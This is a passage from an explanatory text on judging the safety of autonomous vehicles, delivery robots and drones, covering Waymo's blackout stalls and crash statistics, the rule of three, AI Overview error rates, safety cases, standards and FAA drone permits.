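Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently counting each stop as a separate car. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic.

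The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the outage, but believes that its staff, who were busy with the emergency, recorded too few incidents. The number of cars that emergency workers had to move is also uncertain. Waymo knows of two, while the city documented at least four.

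The power cut also overloaded the other people who might have cleared the streets, so all three groups that backed up the cars had more work at once. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Towing companies reported a surge of requests, according to Jacobs in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*. The hotline's problems were already evident in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during an emergency without getting an effective response.

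Suspending the service did not quickly reduce requests for help, because the cars already on the road still had to get through dark junctions to park or return to a depot. A company would do better to act as soon as requests start to rise. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available taxis when necessary. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about failed traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

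Fewer requests for human help shorten queues but give people fewer chances to catch mistakes. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the dark light as a four-way stop could be wrong. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, partly over how its cars handle manually controlled junctions. The change after the blackout therefore depends on the cars reliably recognising an officer's signals.

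A California law gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds. More hotline staff would help companies meet that limit, but San Francisco's fire department says that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage because it could also bring down the mobile network and cut the cars off from their remote assistants. Companies design their vehicles to pull over if they lose that connection. One car can usually find a space, but several hundred pulling over at once could obstruct streets that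 fire engines and evacuees need. Koopman has suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A drill could include cutting the cars' connection and having dispatchers all call the hotline at once.

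## How much evidence shows that a system is safe

Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 150 million miles before a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of them stopped in the streets. Even a record that long can lack any example of a particular failure, because the conditions for it have not yet occurred. Checking the sixth premise, that the record is long enough to reveal rare harm, therefore partly involves calculating how much use is needed to rule out a harm, and that amount increases as the harm gets rarer.

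### Rates and luck

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, such as miles, deliveries or searches. Two collisions in 4 million miles make a rate of 0.5 per million miles. The failures and the exposure must cover the same activity, but often they don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but it counts incidents from many places and miles only from California. The rate is also hard to compare with the human drivers' rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the incidents include near misses and software faults that police would not record for a human driver. The researchers themselves advise caution.

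A less obvious mistake is to compare a driverless fleet's crashed vehicles with human drivers' crashes. Waymo points out that American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash almost 1.8 times as often.

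Even a correctly calculated injury rate depends partly on luck, so identical robots can have different records. Suppose the pharmacy's delivery robot injures one person in every 20,000 deliveries on average. Over 20,000 deliveries, it has a 37 percent chance of injuring nobody, a 37 percent chance of injuring one person, and a 26 percent chance of injuring two or more.

A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. It leaves out rates so low that a count this high would be very unlikely, and rates so high that a count this low would be very unlikely. If chance is the only source of error, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. They don't account for missing records or for testing in the wrong place.

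### The rule of three

If a failure happens at a rate of r per mile, each mile passes without one with probability 1 − r. The probability that n miles all pass without one is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The approximation is very close when r is small. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the system would complete n miles without a failure less than one time in 20.

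The pharmacy's 1,000 deliveries without an injury rule out only injury rates above about one in 333 deliveries. Ruling out a rate of one in 20,000 would take 60,000 deliveries without an injury, or more than four years at 40 a day.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

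The rate has hardly changed since then. In its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025.

| American rate to match | Failures per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
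| Deaths, first quarter of 2026 | 0.99 | 303 million |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |

The figure for early 2026 comes from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The first quarter usually has a low death rate, so the full-year figure is a better standard. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can gather useful evidence about them in a few million miles.

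These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths. With a single death, the requirement at the 2025 rate rises from 272 million miles to about 431 million. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths over 272 million miles, with a more than 75 percent chance of at least one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20 percent would require a company to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

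### One collision in a million miles

One of Coco's delivery robots went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026. Coco said it was the first collision with "a structure like this" in more than 1 million miles of deliveries, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. A single event is too little evidence to conclude that such collisions happen about once per million miles.

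The 95 percent interval for the collision rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 per million miles, or from one collision every 40 million miles to one every 180,000. In a million miles, there would be about a 2.5 percent chance of one or more collisions at the lowest rate, and about a 2.5 percent chance of one or none at the highest. A fleet that drove a million miles a year might therefore break a shelter as rarely as once every 40 years or as often as about once every nine weeks.

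Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to this hazard. A robot in a district without glass shelters adds miles to the total without risking such a collision, and Coco began operating in Chicago only in late 2024. The number of shelters its robots had passed would be a better measure. Coco's category is also narrow, since it excludes collisions with people, dogs or parked cars.

### The longest record

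Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected at human rate | Waymo's count | Reduction (95% interval) |
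|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts are calculated from the differences Waymo published, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rates are exactly right. The counts include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The reduction in serious injuries has the widest interval because it is based on only three crashes, but even the lower end of that interval is a large improvement.

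The human benchmark uses police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo excludes freeways from both its own data and the human data, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are on those measures.

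The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 169. These front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and the published table does not show which vehicle was in front.

In September, Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, counting one person for each injury crash prevented. "At least" is too strong because 841 is an estimate. It depends heavily on a correction, drawn from national data, for human drivers' injury crashes that were not reported to the police. If all of those crashes had been reported, which is an extreme assumption, the estimate would be about 510.

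### What critics object to

Analysts point out in Quartz (2026) that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark covers the same kinds of street, which makes the comparison fairer but limits the conclusion to those streets. The five areas get little or no snow, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the record is weak evidence about winter or freeway driving.

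The match isn't perfect even in those areas. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the available mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Its cars also often travel with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that its own airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set them off are 95 percent rarer than the benchmark. This reply is convincing, because empty cars can explain fewer injuries but not fewer crashes.

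Another objection is that the average human driver may be a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or driving old cars. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, addressed part of this objection in a study with Waymo that compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

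No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But even if their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64 percent lower than theirs. To match Waymo, they would need a rate less than a fifth of the average.

Waymo also changed its software repeatedly during the count, so the total combines several versions, some of which are no longer in use. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few per version for firm conclusions, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Earlier results support this reply. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, almost the same as now. From the end of December 2025 to the end of June 2026, the number of serious crashes expected at the human rate rose from 38 to 58, while Waymo's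 count stayed at three. But that count could still rise, because Waymo classifies severity from police reports and marks a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the report.

Under the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that its rate is no worse than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives millions of miles a week, so this could take a matter of weeks if the whole fleet ran the same version. The next update would partly restart the count, and a serious flaw could hurt people while the miles accumulated.

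Waymo and its critics agree that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Its total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly what the rule of three requires at the 2025 national death rate, but that is enough only if the fleet has had no deaths, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it would be the wrong benchmark for the streets where Waymo drives.

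Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause. The study could not detect new kinds of fatal crashes that only a machine would cause, because its sample contained only crashes that happened with human drivers.

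Liu and colleagues propose a way to search for such crashes without driving billions of miles. They simulate traffic in which dangerous events are much more frequent than on real roads, then correct for this in the final crash rate. In a simplified version, if other drivers cut in 1,000 times as often as they really do, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The accuracy of the final rate depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

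### Safer than whom?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and, now empty, turned left into a side street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road between it and a large Chevrolet. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

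These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Police said the girl had crossed the street away from a crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

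Waymo disclosed the collision in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that, by its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. If both figures are right, the difference matters a great deal, because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed. A car at 14 miles an hour carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6. The NTSB has not published an impact speed.

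Waymo's model puts a human driver in "this same situation", reacting to the same sudden appearance, so the comparison tests reactions but not how a human would have approached the school. Philip Koopman argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and so would never have needed a panic stop. He notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* makes the more general objection that a company can call a crash physically unavoidable only by ignoring what a careful driver would have done beforehand.

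Waymo's figures give his argument some support. When a car brakes with constant force, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The Waymo slowed from 17 miles an hour to at most 6, so the square fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253. For a car going 15 miles an hour, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, the square would need to fall by only 15², or 225, so if it had braked equally hard from the same point, it would apparently have stopped before reaching her.

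In Waymo's favour, its car was already travelling 8 miles an hour below the limit, and plenty of human drivers would probably have been going faster. Its cars have had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. One collision can't overturn that record, but a car that is much safer than the average driver around pedestrians can still go too fast past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining whether this car was being driven cautiously enough for the time and place. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the agency, wants Waymo to release the video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

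A city deciding whether driverless taxis would reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they would replace, for whom the average driver is a reasonable stand-in. A parent outside a school may fairly expect more of a company's cars than of the average driver, especially when the company can slow all its cars near schools with one software change.

### How many search answers are wrong

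Search is used on an enormous scale, and the difficulty lies in its error rate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and in Oumi's test 9 percent of AI Overviews answered the question wrongly. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of all searches produce an Overview, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or 616 million a day. If every search produced one, the total would be 450 billion a year.

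That share is uncertain. Xu and colleagues saw Overviews on 13.7 percent of trending searches, while participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment saw them on about 42 percent of their searches. The error rate is even more uncertain, because Oumi used trivia questions that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. The table repeats the calculation with these shares and with a hypothetical lower error rate of 1 percent.

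| Share of searches with an Overview | Overviews per year | Wrong per day at 9% | Wrong per day at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 685 billion | 169 million | 19 million |
| 42% | 2.1 trillion | 518 million | 58 million |
| 50% | 2.5 trillion | 616 million | 68 million |

The highest figure is more than 30 times the lowest, but all of them are large, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Google shows people millions of wrong answers a day. Nobody seems to have published the evidence needed to support a claim of "hundreds of millions".

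Testing more trivia questions would not show how often Google's AI Overviews are wrong in ordinary searches. Oumi's 9 percent error rate comes from 4,326 searches, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 10 percent. That interval accounts for chance variation in the results on such questions, but not for the much larger doubt about whether they resemble ordinary searches. A smaller random sample of real searches would be far more useful. If Google drew 1,000 Overviews at random from real searches and human checkers found 30 wrong, the error rate would lie between about 2 and 4.3 percent.

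Measuring the rate of rare, dangerous mistakes requires a much larger sample. If checkers found none in 10,000 random Overviews, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, checkers would have to read 3 million Overviews without finding a dangerous mistake.

### What delivery companies leave out

Delivery companies readily announce how many vehicles they run and how many orders they have delivered. These figures measure or at least suggest exposure. A safety rate also requires a count of failures, and sidewalk-robot companies seem to publish nothing comparable to Waymo's tables of injuries by city and type of crash. Coco's statement about the bus shelter covered one kind of collision and gave a rounded mileage. Serve's statement about its own shelter crash two days earlier, as reported by Fox Business, gave neither a mileage nor a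 count of previous collisions.

The public sometimes learns of an injury only because a reporter looks for it. 404 Media used a public records request to obtain a police report about a Starship delivery robot at Arizona State University, which it describes in *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. According to the police report, the robot abruptly changed direction and knocked over a university employee, injuring her. It began to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. The report also records that a Starship employee wanted to offer her the company's insurance details and promo codes for its deliveries. Starship operated at 30 American universities at the time. One report from one campus cannot show whether such injuries are common, and neither can the absence of reports from the other 29.

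Federal investigators have published detailed reports on several of Amazon's drone crashes, but there is apparently no regular public count of its drone flights to compare them with.

Sidewalk robot companies could publish useful safety data without revealing secret technical information. The data would include miles and deliveries by city, every contact with a person regardless of fault, every injury, and every time a robot blocked someone's way for more than, say, a minute. Waymo can publish its record partly because federal rules already require it to report crashes, and because police records provide a human benchmark. Sidewalks have no such benchmark, but the companies say their robots replace cars, so the robots could be compared with deliveries made by car.

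Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, two-mile deliveries by car would result in about 7.5 injury crashes per million deliveries. By the rule of three, a robot company that made about 400,000 deliveries without injuring anyone could show that it was no worse than delivery by car. If it had injured a few people, it would need more deliveries, but a large operator could still reach that number within a few years.

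## Safety cases, standards and permits

A delivery company would need about 400,000 deliveries without an injury to show that its robots are no more dangerous than cars, but someone has to decide whether to allow the first delivery. At that stage the company has a design and some test results but no record of use. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence such as the design and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

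### The parts of a safety case

The main claim is the conclusion the company wants others to accept. Sub-claims are smaller statements that together should make the main claim true. The context is the place, conditions and manner of use to which the claims apply. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and operating records. A defeater is a reason a claim may be false even if its evidence is correct. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top, so that a reviewer can look for branches with no evidence underneath.

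*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent method called Assurance 2.0. The writers of a safety case search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also uses side claims, which justify a step in the reasoning. For example, if a company argues that its robot is safe because it has dealt with four hazards, it needs a side claim that there are no others.

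### A robot crosses a street

Suppose the pharmacy's robot has to cross a street to reach customers. The main claim of its safety case is that the robot is acceptably safe when it uses marked crossings on approved routes, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 5 miles an hour.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It sets off only if it can reach the far side before any vehicle arrives | Trials with cars approaching at known speeds | A parked van hides an approaching car |
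| 2. It stops before hitting anything in its path | 10,000 trials with people, dogs, bins and posts | An obstacle that its sensors cannot detect |
| 3. It never comes to a halt in the road | Trials in which it loses its phone signal halfway | Something blocks the ramp on the far side |
| 4. It crosses only in the stated conditions | Tests of its map limits and rain sensor | Roadworks have moved the crossing |

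The first sub-claim implies a minimum detection range for the sensors. At 5 miles an hour, the robot needs about 5.4 seconds to cross a 12-metre street. Allowing another 2 seconds for it to start moving and get its whole body onto the far pavement brings the total to 7.4 seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 99 metres in that time, so the robot must detect cars at least that far away. For a car at 40 miles an hour, the distance is 132 metres. If the company tested its sensors only up to 100 metres, a speeding driver is another defeater.

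If there is a bus shelter with a clean glass wall beside the ramp on the far side, the second sub-claim fails, because the robot would drive into the glass, as one did in Chicago. The results of all 10,000 trials are still correct, but the trials included nothing that the sensors couldn't detect. The third sub-claim may fail as well, since a robot that hits the shelter could stop with its back wheels in the road. If the company relied on a side claim that its sensors miss different things, the glass makes that false too.

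The company could add an ultrasonic sensor and run new trials with clean, dirty and wet glass. It could instead map the shelters and choose other crossings, but this requires a new sub-claim that the map shows every glass wall near a crossing, which a new, unmapped shelter would make false. Or it could slow the robot near shelters and argue that a gentle bump against glass is acceptable, which requires evidence about the speed at which the glass breaks. In each case, it should also look for other things its sensors would miss for the same reason, such as glass doors.

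### What the standards require

A company that writes its own safety case could leave out sub-claims that are hard to support. Standards limit this by setting out what engineers should consider. The main standards address different causes of harm.

| Standard | Main subject | Question it raises about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | What happens if the lidar stops working? |
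| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough | What can a working lidar not detect? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles, including its training data and monitoring | Did the training images include bus shelters? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The overall safety of automated driving systems | Is the whole machine safe with no driver to take over? |
| UL 4600 | What an autonomous product's safety case must cover | Does the case deal with obstacles that every sensor misses? |

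ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, so a team could follow it perfectly and still build a robot that drives into glass with every part working. ISO 21448 covers that gap. UL 4600 gives long lists of topics that the safety case has to address, but sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles. The ISO documents are for road vehicles, so a sidewalk-robot company would be using them outside their intended scope.

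In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) repeat the observation that people can read ISO 26262 as treating the safety case as paperwork to finish just before release, whereas UL 4600 encourages them to build the product around it. The researchers add that ISO 26262 does allow engineers to revise earlier work, but in their experience the car industry commonly leaves the safety argument until the end.

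The University of York has published two guides to writing the argument. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, such as the model that detects pedestrians. Developers follow six stages, from safety requirements through training data to deployment, and each stage produces evidence for the safety case. SACE covers the whole autonomous machine in its surroundings, including what it does when it leaves the conditions it was built for. The robot's developers could use AMLAS to help show that the model detects people in 99.9 percent of test images, and SACE to help show whether that rate is high enough for that street.

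Chen and colleagues point out that AMLAS requires evidence that is laborious to produce, and that it focuses more on development than on learning or adaptation during use. They also warn against relying on standards alone for end-to-end systems, in which one model turns camera images into driving commands, because nobody has yet validated standards for them. It is also harder to argue that such systems are safe, because without a separate detection stage, an engineer can't easily test whether the system detects a car separately from whether it waits for the car.

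Authorities differ on whether they require a safety argument. According to Loba and colleagues, international regulation requires manufacturers to provide one before an automated vehicle can get type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and following these standards is voluntary.

### Software that notices unfamiliar inputs

The robot's fourth sub-claim depends on detecting when conditions no longer match those in the safety case. A rain sensor and a map can detect some of these changes. For less obvious ones, developers use out-of-distribution detection, software that flags inputs unlike the model's training data.

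*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to illustrate three problems that out-of-distribution detection has to catch. The first is a sign outside the car's operational design domain, such as a Chinese sign for a car built for Europe. Keeping the car in Europe prevents this problem, but not the other two. The model may have seen a rare European sign in only a handful of training images. It may also have failed to learn a sign that is well represented in those images, because of how the developers set up the training.

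In a safety case, the detector supports the claim that the design assumptions still hold. Hodge and colleagues want the operator to log every violation of these assumptions, since any of them may invalidate part of the case. They also want the operator to decide in advance how the machine responds to an alert. The robot, for example, might wait at the kerb and request help.

When unfamiliar scenes are rare, most alarms from a detector meant to flag them can be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and 0.1 percent of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also raises about 1,000 false alarms. If the robot stops at every alarm, more than ten in eleven stops are unnecessary, and a stopped robot can itself be a hazard. The company can reduce false alarms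 by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

No setting would make the detector flag the glass, because the readings from a clean pane look like those from an empty pavement, which is about the most familiar input a robot receives. The detector is also hard to test, because testers can only try it on unfamiliar things they have thought of. It is a sensible extra layer, but a safety argument based on it alone would hold only if the robot always received some sign of what it had missed.

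### A driving test for driverless cars

All these methods involve examining the machine's internals or how its developers built it. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan propose that an outside body should test how a driverless car behaves, without needing to know how it works. They argue that existing standards focus on the vehicle's own functions and so can miss harm it causes in surrounding traffic.

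Their proposal has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test. Examiners put the car through easy and dangerous versions of known situations, such as following another vehicle or dealing with one that cuts in, and record whether it crashes. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the driving system into realistic simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting for the change. This second test also penalises a car for getting into dangerous situations. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will face more sudden cut-ins, so its crash rate will rise even if it reacts well to each one.

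This kind of test is fair between companies and lets them keep their software secret. But it doesn't show why a car passed, so it is hard to tell whether the next software version would also pass. Companies could also tune their cars to the known situations, much as driving schools teach the local test routes. Varying the situations would make that harder, but the simulated traffic is a better protection because no one can rehearse all of it. Liu and colleagues tried the method on an open-source driving system, so their results don't show how the large commercial fleets compare.

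The Michigan test would be good evidence in a safety case but couldn't replace one, because it doesn't test, for example, whether remote staff can cope when a whole fleet needs help.

### Can a company argue honestly about its own product?

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to conclude that it is. Loba and colleagues describe how this happens when a team gathers evidence before writing the safety argument. The team builds the argument around the evidence it has and leaves out any hazard that nobody tested. They note that this bias has contributed to severe incidents, including in aviation.

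The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

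The company that profits from a product usually writes its safety case. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding legal liability is a key reason for a company to have one. This motive can encourage care, since a weak argument will look bad in court. But a company that expects a judge to read the document may hesitate to list every doubt, and omitting doubts makes it much less useful to the engineers.

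One response is to have an independent reviewer assess the case, with the power to reject it. Assurance 2.0 helps because the reviewer can begin with the list of defeaters, and a very short list is suspicious. Independence is not enough, though. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer also needs enough time, access to the raw results, and no reason to fear losing the next contract.

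UL 4600 encourages companies to attach numbers to their claims and track them in use, which makes contrary evidence harder to dismiss. For example, the pharmacy could predict that a driver will have to brake for the robot in no more than one crossing in 10,000. If this happens five times in the first 10,000 crossings, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, since five or more would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time at the predicted rate. The pharmacy would find out long before anybody got hurt. Somebody still has to choose indicators that could show that the company's claims are wrong, which a count of successful deliveries would not do.

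Safety cases also go out of date. A new version of the lidar software may undermine trials run on the old one, while the safety case still cites them. Loba and colleagues therefore propose that engineers develop the safety argument alongside the design from the start and keep revising it after release. If each piece of evidence is linked to the sub-claims it supports, an engineer who changes the lidar software can quickly list the trials to repeat. A case kept this way would have shown that Amazon's old altitude tests were out of date after the software update that led to the two drone crashes in Oregon.

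Chen and colleagues describe writing and maintaining safety cases by hand as slow, costly and prone to inconsistency. They offer spreadsheet templates that divide a vehicle's life into requirements, testing and use after release. For each phase, the templates list people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings for the writer to consider. These prompts would probably have led someone to write "weather" and "light" beside the robot's sensors, but it is doubtful that anyone would have added "glass".

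Nobody seems to have measured whether products with safety cases cause fewer accidents than similar products without them. The best argument for safety cases is that when something goes wrong, a written case shows which belief was false, so the company can look for other products and places that depend on it.

### Permits for drones

American drone companies need the FAA's permission to fly. Under its Part 107 rules, the pilot or a chain of observers must keep most commercial drones in sight throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. That is impractical for deliveries across a city, so large delivery companies instead get certificates under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines and other small air carriers. Seven drone operators have one, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

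Part 108, a proposed rule, would replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a think tank analysis, explains that operators would show that their systems meet defined safety standards and could then fly in many places without asking again. Responsibility would move from the pilot to the company, which would have to employ a supervisor for overall safety and coordinators to monitor the flights. Requirements would be stricter over more densely populated areas.

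The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from then to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline. Last year's government shutdown caused part of the delay, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. A senior Transportation Department official said the department had held up the rule to avoid tying it to technology that might soon be obsolete. He expected the final text to be close to the published proposal.

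The proposal's most disputed provision would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft to yield to delivery drones. It would apply to aircraft without ADS-B Out, a device many aircraft carry to broadcast their position, or an approved alternative. Aircraft would be exempt when using an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most crowded areas. More than half of the original public comments dealt with right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA invited more comments in January.

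Drone makers argue that detecting aircraft that broadcast nothing is technically very hard, and that more of those aircraft should carry a broadcasting device. Private pilots' groups answer that many older aircraft cannot reasonably take the equipment, and that drones, as the newcomers, should do the avoiding. The pilots have the stronger case on one practical point, because a pilot can yield only to a drone he or she has spotted. If Amazon's drone, at 67 miles an hour, and a light aircraft, at 110, fly straight at each other, the gap closes by about 79 metres a second. To get ten seconds' warning, the pilot would have to spot a small drone nearly 800 metres away.

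CSIS's more basic objection is that the proposal relies on population density to decide where drones must detect silent aircraft, meaning those that don't broadcast their position. Drones would have to do so only in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Population density helps predict the harm from a falling drone, but it is a poor guide to the chance of meeting another aircraft. Crop-spraying planes, for example, fly low over fields where hardly anyone lives. CSIS recommends requiring drones to detect other aircraft without relying on broadcasts wherever they are likely to meet silent ones, and encouraging broadcasts as a second layer. In a safety case, "other aircraft broadcast their position" is a sub-claim with an obvious defeater, which independent detection would address.

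Even a good permit covers only what a regulator can examine in advance. Amazon was making approved deliveries when two of its drones hit the crane in Arizona, but the crane had gone up that morning, so no certificate could have listed it. CSIS also worries about the period after approval, because the proposal has little on maintenance and the FAA may lack the staff to inspect so many new operators.

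### Permits for sidewalk robots

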